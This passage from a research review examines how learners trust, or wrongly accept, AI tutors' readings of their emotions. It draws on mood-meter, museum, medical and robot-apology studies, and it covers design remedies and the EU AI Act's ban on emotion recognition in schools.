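|---|---|---|---|
| Cramer and colleagues | Feelings of a person in a video | Yes | Trust in the robot |
| Springer and Whittaker | Participant's own mood | No | Perceived accuracy |
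| Maehigashi and colleagues | Sums or emotions in photographs | Yes | Trust in the partner |
| Novak and colleagues | Participant's preferred difficulty | Yes | Perceived competence of the participant |
| Vu and colleagues | Student's answers and questions | No | Opinions of the tutor |
| Kraus and colleagues | Student's own confusion or frustration | No | Trust in the robot tutor |

The evidence applies best to trust in the tutor's readings of emotion. A student who is sure that the tutor has misread her will probably be less likely to believe its next remark about her feelings, just as E-meter users doubted the dial when its reading conflicted with their own. This prediction doesn't rely on anything specific to tutors, but the size of the effect is unknown.

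It is less clear that a student who has been misread would lose trust in the tutor as a whole. The robot in the videos and the aid that looked for soldiers gave people little else to judge them by. A tutor may misread a student twice in an hour and still give her ten useful hints, each of which she can check. If she trusts each of the tutor's functions separately, which Lee and See call functional specificity, she will discount the remarks about her mood and keep using the hints. The forgiving reactions in Vu and colleagues' interviews make that response plausible, but those students met each tutor only once. A student who hears every day for a term that she looks bored may be less patient.

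The evidence is weakest on whether learners trust the tutor's intentions. Students' dislike of monitoring and their doubts about whether an AI can care suggest that a misreading could make a tutor seem intrusive or insincere. But nobody has compared a monitoring tutor that reads learners correctly with one that misreads them, so it is impossible to say how much of the distrust would come from the errors.

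Researchers could run that comparison by adapting Novak and colleagues' method. Students would report their feelings every few minutes, supposedly for a later check, while a tutor commented on those feelings, correctly 50%, 70% or 90% of the time depending on the group. Another group's tutor would make no such comments, and every group would receive the same mathematics teaching. Afterwards, students would rate the tutor's readings, teaching and intentions separately, and the software would record how often they used its hints. Planting errors in educational software is feasible, since students in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) were given fluent but deliberately wrong answers while testing chatbots they had designed. False statements about a child's feelings would need more care, because some children might believe them.

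## When learners believe a wrong reading

When a tutor tells a student who was concentrating that she is confused, she may reject the claim or wonder whether the tutor detected something she missed. If she accepts the claim, she keeps trusting the tutor, and nobody may ever discover the error. The experiments on this kind of belief were done with mood-reading software, in a museum and in medicine, not in tutoring.

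### A mood meter that moved at random

In *Dice in the Black Box* (2017), Springer, Hollis and Whittaker tested a version of the E-meter that analysed nothing, before they built the working one. They asked people to write a paragraph about each of three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. A caption said that the dial showed how positive or negative an algorithm rated their writing. The dial actually moved slightly at random after every word of more than four letters, skipping short words such as "the" so that it looked selective. It also drifted slowly towards positive or negative, whatever the person wrote.

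Twelve people tried the meter, four of them contacts of the researchers and eight of them volunteers from Reddit. Their median rating was 5 ("slightly accurate") on a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Nearly twice as many people rated the meter accurate as rated it inaccurate.

These numbers are less striking than they seem. In a group of 12, "nearly twice as many" means about seven people at most rated the meter accurate. A dial that drifts one way or the other will match the general mood of about half its users, or six people, by chance. Many participants had also written about both good and bad events, so either direction could seem partly right.

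The participants' comments are better evidence of misplaced belief. Several people tested the meter and were satisfied with it. One saw the dial rise at "father" and "trust", and inferred that the program counted family and trust as good. But a random dial will move the expected way for two words in a row about one time in four. Others made excuses for the meter, such as "I did not give it enough to work with."

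Three participants wrote as if the program could detect real feelings that their words didn't show. One thought the dial was too negative for the text but noted having had a hard week. Reasoning like this makes a reading almost impossible to refute, because people can credit the program with detecting their real feelings even when the reading doesn't match what they wrote.

Springer and colleagues describe similar deference to KnowMe, an earlier program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Users hesitated to correct its descriptions of them even when they disagreed.

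### Finding reasons to agree

People can also persuade themselves that software has read their face correctly. In *Sensitive Pictures*, Benford, Løvlie and colleagues (2022) studied visitors to the Munch Museum in Oslo, who listened to emotional stories about the paintings and then took a simulated phone call from the artist. A camera filmed them during the call, and software estimated their enjoyment, engagement and frustration. Each visitor received a postcard with a result such as "It seems like this experience has left you very frustrated" and a question about whether this was what they had felt.

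The researchers interviewed 39 of the 132 people who completed the visit. Eleven clearly agreed with the postcard, 19 partly agreed and two were sceptical. The other seven did not answer. Several visitors said they were not frustrated, then found a reason they might have been. One had described the phone call as "very touching" but, on reading "very frustrated", decided that the museum had shown fewer paintings than expected. Another wondered if the camera had picked up back pain, and a third blamed a full bladder.

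Some of this agreement may have been politeness, since the researchers asked their questions in person. The postcard also showed visitors' own ratings and descriptions of their feelings, so agreeing with it did not always mean agreeing with the camera's readings. There was no independent record of how people felt during the call, so nobody can say how many of the readings were wrong.

The frustration readings in particular may be unreliable. The software inferred frustration from a raised upper lip, a raised chin and head movement. Talking also moves the mouth, chin and head, and 33 of the 39 interviewees said they had tried to answer Munch out loud, so the software may have classified some speech as frustration.

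Visitors spent an average of an hour on the experience, long enough for almost anyone to recall something irritating. A student who is told after a lesson that she seemed confused could search her memory in the same way, and would probably find a moment that fits. This is a problem when developers check a detector by showing learners its reading and asking if it was right, as the *MathBuddy* researchers did.

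### Can a reading change the feeling?

Visitors who invented a reason for their frustration may have changed only their account of the past. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), Hollis and colleagues tested whether a system's label affects how people judge their present emotions. They showed 64 people data from a sensor that measured their skin conductance. Depending on the condition, the system described the data as a measure of how "alert and engaged" they were, described it as a measure of how "stressed" they were, or gave no interpretation.

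The label significantly influenced the emotions people reported. Some people overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about them, although participants also described ways of testing it.

The study's abstract doesn't give the size of the effect. If each person saw one version, with about 21 people per version, a simple comparison of two groups would need a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations to reach significance. That would be a moderate effect, but small studies with significant results tend to overestimate effect sizes.

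The labels in this experiment were unsupported rather than plainly false. Skin conductance can rise with excitement or stress, and the sensor can't distinguish the two. A lowered brow on a tutor's camera is similarly ambiguous, and the tutor could describe it as "concentrating hard" or "confused". If labels affect learners as they did these participants, the choice of word could influence how the student sees her own effort.

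Other studies suggest the same. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which false feedback about stress changed how stressful people found a difficult task. Wang, Zhang and Macdonald found that playing people a fast heartbeat, as sound or vibration, could raise their anxiety and heart rate. This is weaker evidence about false readings, because a fast pulse might unsettle even someone who knows it isn't their own.

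Of these studies, the one most like a lesson found no such harm. Hollis (2018), in *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’*, had people use an automatic stress tracker during a timed test of mathematical word problems. One group was told the tracker was for reducing stress, another that it was for understanding themselves, and a third was given no purpose. Well-being did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the experiment varied the tracker's stated purpose, not its readings, so it doesn't show that a false reading would be harmless.

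### What people think these systems can do

Hollis describes a survey of 188 people about the personal data they would like technology to track. Of those who chose emotion, 63% gave self-understanding as their main reason. One respondent explained, "Sometimes i cannot tell even my own emotions". Someone who buys a tracker because they cannot identify their own emotions will have difficulty noticing when it is wrong.

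In *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, Grill and Andalibi (2022) interviewed 13 American social media users about imaginary systems that detected emotions from posts. They were studying folk theories, the informal explanations that people without technical training use to make sense of a system they can't inspect.

Some participants held what the researchers call a "techno-promise" theory, the belief that technology such as AI must by nature be highly accurate. People who start from this belief don't need to see the system perform well to trust its accuracy. Others doubted that any technology could detect a person's inner emotions, which they described as complex and dependent on the situation. The group was small and mostly university-educated, and the researchers did not try to estimate how common each theory is.

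Participants who believed a system was accurate did not necessarily like it. Many participants found the idea of highly accurate readings uncomfortable, and some saw it as a threat to their agency. Grill and Andalibi also cite research in which people preferred wrong but flattering descriptions of themselves. This suggests a student would challenge a wrong "you were bored" more readily than a wrong "you were concentrating well".

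Students do not always believe a system's reading of their emotions. The same review mentions a study of emotion recognition in education in which students questioned the system's accuracy in a survey that hadn't asked about it. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), people in online conversations saw an automatic analysis of the emotions in their own messages. Of these people, 58.3% appreciated the analysis, but others noticed that it did not match their feelings and disregarded it.

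Repeated use may help people find a detector's weaknesses. Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues (2024), in *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*, asked people to try Morphcast, an existing program that classifies emotions from faces, in their daily lives for about a week. Each time, participants photographed their face and surroundings and wrote down how they felt. After that, they saw the program's classification and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5.

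In interviews afterwards, participants criticised the idea of reading emotions this way, suggested causes for the errors and described mistakes the program kept making about them. The museum visitors had been far more willing to agree. One likely reason is that Howell and colleagues' participants had committed to an answer before they saw the program's, so they could not quietly adjust it. They also saw many readings instead of one. But the researchers had designed the study to encourage criticism, which could account for much of the difference.

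### Do novices rely too much?

Beginners may be more easily persuaded than other learners. Qadir and Mumtaz predict that novices, who lack confidence, will rely on AI tutors too much and experts too little, but they can't test this with their YouTube comments because they didn't measure the commenters' expertise. In a sample of 150 comments on debates between AI systems, 145 neither questioned nor endorsed the content's credibility. Qadir and Mumtaz interpret this as implicit trust, but a comment that doesn't address credibility, such as a joke, doesn't show whether the commenter believed the video.

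For the contrast between novices and experts, they cite a single medical experiment, *Do as AI say* by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021). It involved 138 radiologists and 127 physicians who worked in internal or emergency medicine and had less experience with chest X-rays. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

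| Result | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Gave a correct diagnosis every time the advice was wrong | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Rated advice lower when it seemed to come from AI | Yes | No significant difference |
| Diagnosed less accurately when advice seemed to come from AI | No significant difference | No significant difference |

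The first two rows fit the claim about novices only loosely. Every participant received advice on every case, so some of the less experienced physicians might have made the same mistakes without it. They were also qualified doctors, so they are a poor stand-in for a 13-year-old learning algebra.

There is less support for the claim about experts. Radiologists said they thought less of advice labelled as coming from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Wrong advice reduced both groups' accuracy by a similar amount. If anything, the radiologists relied too much on bad advice.

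Relying on advice is also sensible when the advice is good. The title of a later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gives its main finding. The experiment recruited fewer doctors than planned, so it could have missed small differences between the two groups.

A learner's position is more complicated than a doctor's, because a learner may be new to algebra but still know her own moods. If the tutor says "you look bored", she has good grounds to reject it. But "you look confused" also implies something about how well she understands the algebra, and a beginner may not be sure of that.

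### Doubting a right answer

Suppose the student is now 90% sure that she understands the equation, and the tutor says she looks confused. Some loss of confidence would be reasonable, and the detector's error rates determine how much. The confusion detector that Bosch and colleagues tested in classrooms caught 42% of confused pupils and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. If the student's own estimate of the chance that she is confused is 10%, the alarm should raise it to:

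(0.10 × 0.42) ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90 × 0.25) ≈ 0.16

She should still be about 84% sure of herself. But she doesn't know the error rates, and a fluent tutor can make a weak estimate sound certain. If she believes the remark, she may cross out a correct line. A tutor that also reads the action log might then treat that change as further evidence of confusion and offer help with a problem its own remark caused.

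### Performing for the camera

Learners may also try to control the emotions they show the tutor. One museum visitor reported "always thinking about how I was showing emotions" during the phone call. Benford and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people on thrill rides wore sensors that sent their heart rate and video to an audience. The riders tended to act out their fear and excitement, perhaps as much because they were fitted with the equipment in public as because their data was shared.

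If a student controls her facial expressions during an algebra lesson, the effort could distract her from the work. It could also hide real confusion, so that the tutor doesn't offer help she needs. If she then sees a report that she was attentive throughout, she has little reason to question the detector, because the report matches the impression she was trying to give.

The next table separates what researchers have observed from what would have to be true for these effects to matter in tutoring.

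| Possible effect | Observed in other settings | Conjecture about tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong reading | Some people made excuses for a random mood meter | Students accept a tutor's false remarks about their feelings |
| Feeling differently | The label on sensor data changed the emotions people reported | "You look confused" makes a student feel confused |
| Doubting a right answer | Doctors diagnosed less accurately after wrong advice | A remark about a student's state, not her answer, has a similar effect |
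| Performing | People changed their writing or monitored their expressions | Students perform attentiveness often enough to learn less |

### Why high trust says little about accuracy

Developers often ask users how much they trust a system or how accurate it seems. Users gave the random E-meter a median rating of 5 out of 7, although it used no information about their feelings, so a similar score for an AI tutor would not show that its detector works. A low score would not show that the detector fails, either. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), people judged software that located faces in pictures. Those who gave it interactive feedback judged the change in its accuracy less favorably than those who gave only binary feedback. An earlier experiment using some of the same measures found that interactive feedback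 made people underestimate the software's accuracy whether or not its performance had changed.

Ratings can even be a poor guide to behaviour. The radiologists rated the AI's advice lower but still followed it. Measuring a detector's accuracy requires comparing its readings with evidence they have not influenced, such as what learners report before they see the tutor's reading.

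## Limiting the damage of wrong readings

Designers can reduce the harm of a wrong reading even if they can't improve the detector. The evidence is mostly indirect, because it comes from studies of detectors, mood meters and robots rather than from trials that compared remedies in a tutor.

### Staying silent when confidence is low

The simplest remedy is for the tutor to comment on a learner's state only when the detector's confidence is fairly high. With a weak detector, a stricter threshold reduces false remarks mainly by reducing remarks of every kind, and many of those that remain are still wrong.

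It also depends on an accurate measure of confidence, which the software that misplaced a student's eyes behind her glasses lacked. A tutor needs to be able to record that it has no reading. *MathBuddy* instead reports "neutral" when it finds no face.

A tutor that stays silent when it is unsure of a student's emotion may do so more often for some students than for others. Face software makes larger errors on darker skin. If its confidence drops as its errors grow, the tutor will respond less often to darker-skinned students' emotions, and if it doesn't, the tutor will make more false remarks to them. To find out which was happening, developers would have to compare how often the tutor responds to each group and how often its remarks are wrong.

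### Asking instead of telling

Suppose the student has written 3x − 2 = 12 and is frowning at it. The detector reports confusion, and the tutor can either tell the student that they are confused or ask about the step.

| | "I can see this bracket is confusing you." | "Is this step unclear?" |
|---|---|---|
| She is confused | She gets a hint, and may feel understood or exposed | She says yes and gets a hint |
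| She is concentrating | She has to reject a false claim about herself, or starts to doubt her work | She says no and carries on after a short interruption |
| What the tutor learns | Nothing, unless she objects | Her own account, which it can use in deciding what to do next |

The hypothetical detector introduced earlier raised 30 alarms, 15 of them wrong. A tutor that told all 30 learners they were confused would be wrong about 15 of them. Asking them instead would avoid these false statements, though 15 of the questions would be unnecessary. If learners answered correctly 80% of the time, 12 of the 15 confused learners would say yes, and so would 3 of the 15 who were not confused. The tutor would then give 15 hints, 12 of them to learners who needed one, but 3 confused learners would get no hint.

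The 80% is also invented, and it may be too high for this example because a student who believes that 3(x − 2) equals 3x − 2 may find the step clear. "What does the 3 multiply?" is a better question, because her answer shows whether she understands the bracket, regardless of her facial expression.

Questions can mislead too. If the tutor asks "Were you feeling frustrated?", the student may search her memory for a reason to agree, as the museum visitors did. A question about the algebra is less suggestive, but a student who hears "Is this step unclear?" ten times in a lesson may conclude that she ought to be struggling.

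The live test of GuruTutor suggested that the detector may do little to improve the timing of such questions. A tutor that asked them at set intervals, or after a wrong answer, might do nearly as well without a camera or an eye tracker.

### Letting the learner see, correct or switch off the reading

A tutor could display its current estimate of the learner's emotion or attention, with one button to reject the estimate and another to turn the detector off. The learner could then correct the tutor when it is wrong. Over time, developers could also use these corrections to fit the model to that learner, an approach that seems to have made webcam gaze models more accurate for individual readers.

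However, users of KnowMe didn't always correct readings they disagreed with. It may help to have students record how they feel before they see the estimate, as people did in the week-long trial of Morphcast. But this interrupts students more often, and those who can see the estimate may try to influence it by changing how they act. Showing the reasons behind an estimate has mixed effects on how accurate people think it is.

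An off switch is only useful if students feel free to use it. If the teacher can see who has turned the detector off, a student may leave it on so she doesn't seem to be hiding something. Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, notes that consent to data collection is widely thought insufficient in institutions where one side holds most of the power, and argues that people also need control over how much authority others give to the reading. An AI tutor could, for example, accept a student's answer when she says she was concentrating, and not send the rejected reading to her teacher.

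### Using logged actions instead of a camera

A detector that uses answers, hint requests and restarts avoids the errors that poor light, glasses or a hand over the mouth cause in face-based detectors. It can also produce a reading more often, as it did in Physics Playground.

However, the log detectors in that game were less accurate overall than the face detectors. Log detectors did better in ASSISTments and Crystal Island, probably in part because those programs record actions that are more informative about the learner's state. A developer therefore can't assume a log will work equally well in every program.

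Removing the camera also leaves the other sources of error in place. A long pause is as ambiguous as a frown, and observers and learners still disagree about the labels. If the tutor says "You seem bored" because of a pause, a student who was thinking will find the remark just as wrong as one based on her face. The log is most useful when the tutor offers help based only on recorded events, such as three wrong answers in a row.

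### Giving the teacher an estimate for the group

The tutor could also tell the teacher how the class as a whole seems to be doing, instead of acting on its readings of individual students. Random errors partly cancel out in an average, and the summary doesn't identify anyone. That might ease the fear of embarrassment that made Australian students prefer automatic hints to help from a teacher alerted by the system.

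A single snapshot of a class from a weak detector is nearly useless. The boredom detector from Physics Playground flagged 58% of bored pupils and 36% of the others. In a class of 25, it would flag about 9 pupils on average if one were bored and about 11 if ten were. Chance typically moves the count by two or three, so the teacher could not tell these two classes apart.

Averaging readings over a whole lesson would help only if the errors varied from one check to the next, and a badly placed lamp can cause the same mistake all morning. A teacher can't tell from even an accurate average which pupil needs help, so averaging suits decisions about the lesson, such as whether to explain brackets again.

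### Repairing trust after a mistake

If the tutor has already told a student something false about herself, it can apologise. The most detailed recent evidence on apologies comes from *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), in which 30 students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in a storage area in the other. In each task it succeeded once and showed a happy face, then failed by design, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each success and failure-with-apology.

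| Average trust | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |
| Share of the loss recovered by the apology | 44% | 38% |

The apology improved students' ratings of the robot's warmth more than their ratings of its competence. In the fetching task, warmth returned to the high 70s, while competence recovered only to the low 60s. After one failure, 90% of the students would have given the robot another chance at a similar task, but only 63% would have after two.

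Naderi and colleagues conclude that performance matters most, and the size of the drops in trust supports that conclusion. But every participant received the apology, so nobody knows how much trust would have returned without one, just because time had passed or the robot was still there and willing to work. The happy face came with every success, so it is hard to separate the effect of good work from the effect of a cheerful display. The evidence for differences between kinds of people is weaker still. Trust fell after the apology in the fetching task among the most pessimistic participants, but there were only five of them.

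The results apply to tutors only loosely. A student can see that a brick is missing, and the robot can fix the mistake by fetching it. When a tutor misreads her mood, it has no sign of the mistake unless she objects, and it can't prove that its next reading is better. It can therefore apologise only if she presses the correction button or tells it that it was wrong. The students in Vu and colleagues' sessions usually played down mistakes that the tutor admitted, but none of those mistakes concerned their feelings.

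An apology, like an explanation, can raise trust in a detector without making it more accurate. Naderi and colleagues suggest that a robot should change its behaviour after two failures, for example by asking a person to confirm its results or switching to a safer method, but they did not test this. A tutor could similarly stop remarking on a student's feelings after she has rejected two remarks in a row.

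If the errors were independent, 25% of students would reach that point after the first two remarks from a tutor whose detector's alarms are right half the time. With the Physics Playground boredom detector, whose alarms were right 6% of the time, about 88% would. The tutor would soon stop commenting on boredom to almost everyone, as it should with such a poor detector.

### What European law bans in schools

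Many of these designs would be illegal in EU schools if they relied on a camera. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The European Commission's *Recital 44* page reproduces lawmakers' reasons from the Act's preamble, including the "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of such systems. These criticisms match the classroom evidence fairly well. A frown can mean something other than confusion, and a model trained on university students detected no confusion in ten-year-olds. The recital adds that monitoring could lead to unfair treatment because schools and employers have power over the people they would monitor.

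The European Commission explained its reading of the ban in February 2025, in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

The Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, which is data about a person's body or movements. Faces, voices, posture, eye movements and typing rhythm all count, but the content of written text does not. A school could therefore use the part of *MathBuddy* that classifies a student's messages, but not the part that classifies her face. Logged answers and hint requests probably fall outside the ban too, since they don't measure the body, although the Commission gives no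 such example. The time between key presses is a less clear case because it is close to typing rhythm.

Software may legally detect a student's smile but may not infer from it that the student is happy. It may also detect fatigue, which counts as a physical state. Of the five states in the RAER collection, a European school could apparently use a camera to detect fatigue but not confusion or enjoyment.

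The European Commission lists inferring "the interest and attention of students" as a prohibited use of emotion recognition, although attention is less obviously an emotion. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives a similar example in *Prohibited practices*. Eye tracking is legal in an online exam if it only records where a student is looking, for instance to catch her reading forbidden notes, but illegal if the software also uses her gaze to detect anxiety. GuruTutor's eye tracker estimated whether students' minds had wandered, so a European school that used it in ordinary lessons would probably break the ban, even though the tutor responded only with mild questions.

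The ban applies to the inference, whatever the tutor says afterwards, so it still covers a tutor that asks "Is this step unclear?" because of a camera reading. Group estimates are harder to judge. The Commission exempts systems that measure the general noise and mood of a crowd, because they infer nothing about individuals. But it treats a system that counts angry faces as inferring individuals' emotions, and says such systems are normally legal only because they aren't usually used in workplaces or schools. The Hanoi system classified each pupil's face before averaging over the class, so it would probably be illegal in a European classroom.

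The medical and safety exception is narrow and would not cover an ordinary algebra tutor. "Safety" means protecting life and health. The exception can cover systems that help a student with autism or make lessons more accessible to blind or deaf students. It does not cover monitoring students' motivation, well-being or satisfaction with their learning, and the Commission excludes even a system meant to detect depression.

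### Where the legal line is unclear

A student may choose to use an emotion-reading language app at home, but her school is not allowed to require it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that the Dutch data protection authority reads the Act's ban as covering distance learning too. Outside schools and workplaces, the Act classes emotion recognition as "high-risk", which places extra duties on the companies that make or use it.

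Lawyers still disagree about some cases that matter for tutors. Kupiec's *Teaching without emotions* argues that the ban applies only where a reading can affect the learner's legal or factual situation, and so doesn't cover purely didactic uses. A developer might use that argument to defend a tutor that adjusts its hints and reports nothing to the school. The European Commission makes a similar exception for role-play, such as training actors or teachers, if the results can't affect anyone's evaluation. But the Commission's flat statement about students' interest and attention makes the defence risky for a mathematics tutor.

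The Future of Privacy Forum also considers it unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotion only as a secondary function. The Commission's exam example suggests that it does. The answer matters for language-model tutors that receive a picture of the learner, because the model may respond to a frown without being asked to assess emotion.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but left this ban in place. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, adds prohibitions on AI systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the changes, which took effect on 27 July 2026, do not suspend the existing prohibitions. They do give companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems. The rules for the category that includes emotion recognition will apply from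 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The Commission also updated its advice for teachers in 2026. Its *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* repeat the ban and its exceptions, as Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* reports.

Data protection law also applies, and regulators have already used it against emotion recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The case concerned customers and employees, but the regulator's worry about people in a subordinate position would apply to pupils too. Kupiec adds that personal data must be accurate enough for its purpose, which a school would find very hard to show for a claim about boredom or frustration, because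 nobody can check the claim against what the student feels.

### Would better accuracy justify it?

Supporters of emotion recognition tend to expect engineers to fix its errors. An opinion piece on the Genetic Literacy Project's page *EU poised to crack down on AI ‘emotion recognition’ capability, fearing abuse* (2023) called most of the criticism misguided and said it overlooked potential benefits. Prégent reports that companies such as iMotions and MorphCast defend the technology as a source of transparency and honesty about feelings. The case for accuracy has some force in tutoring, since a better detector would have given UNC-ITSpoke, the spoken physics tutor, more chances to help uncertain students.

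EPIC, an American privacy group, told the Dutch authority in 2024 that reading emotions from outward signs is likely impossible, partly because people often show feelings they don't have. Caso (2025) argues in *In the name of security (against science)* that the EU ban is too narrow, because lawmakers doubted the science but prohibited the technology in only a few settings.

Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, argues that even an "ideal" system, one that read feelings reliably, in real time, and across individuals and cultures, would do harm. People use expressions to do things as well as to reveal what they feel. A teacher may hide her frustration so as not to discourage a struggling student. If the system accurately revealed her frustration to the student, her calm tone would no longer keep the student from being discouraged. Accurate readings could also undermine apologies and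 reassurance, because people often have to offer them before their feelings match their words.

Prégent argues that even if people adapted, as they have to other losses of privacy, the new customs would not serve the same purpose as the old ones. If others judged an apology by the irritation a sensor found behind it, nobody could commit to making peace while still annoyed. She accepts that exposing feelings might prevent harm in some narrow, high-stakes settings, but she doesn't think this justifies exposing them in everyday life.

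Prégent's argument is philosophical, and no experiment has tested it in tutoring. She says that the harms differ between uses. A tutor that privately used a correct reading to choose the next equation would not expose the student to anyone. The argument applies best when the tutor reveals its reading, by commenting aloud or reporting to a teacher. A student who puts on a determined face and keeps working may be trying to become as patient as she looks, and telling her "You seem frustrated" could undermine the attempt even if it is true.

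Kupiec reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds. He thinks the EU ban rests mainly on the power that schools have over students, and only partly on weak science. A more accurate detector would therefore leave the main reason for the ban in place, because it would not reduce that power and might even increase it. The Australian students who ranked autonomy and privacy above accuracy seem to have had a similar concern. A supporter of affect detection could accept this and still defend a tutor that an adult chooses to use at home and that does not share its readings, which the ban allows.
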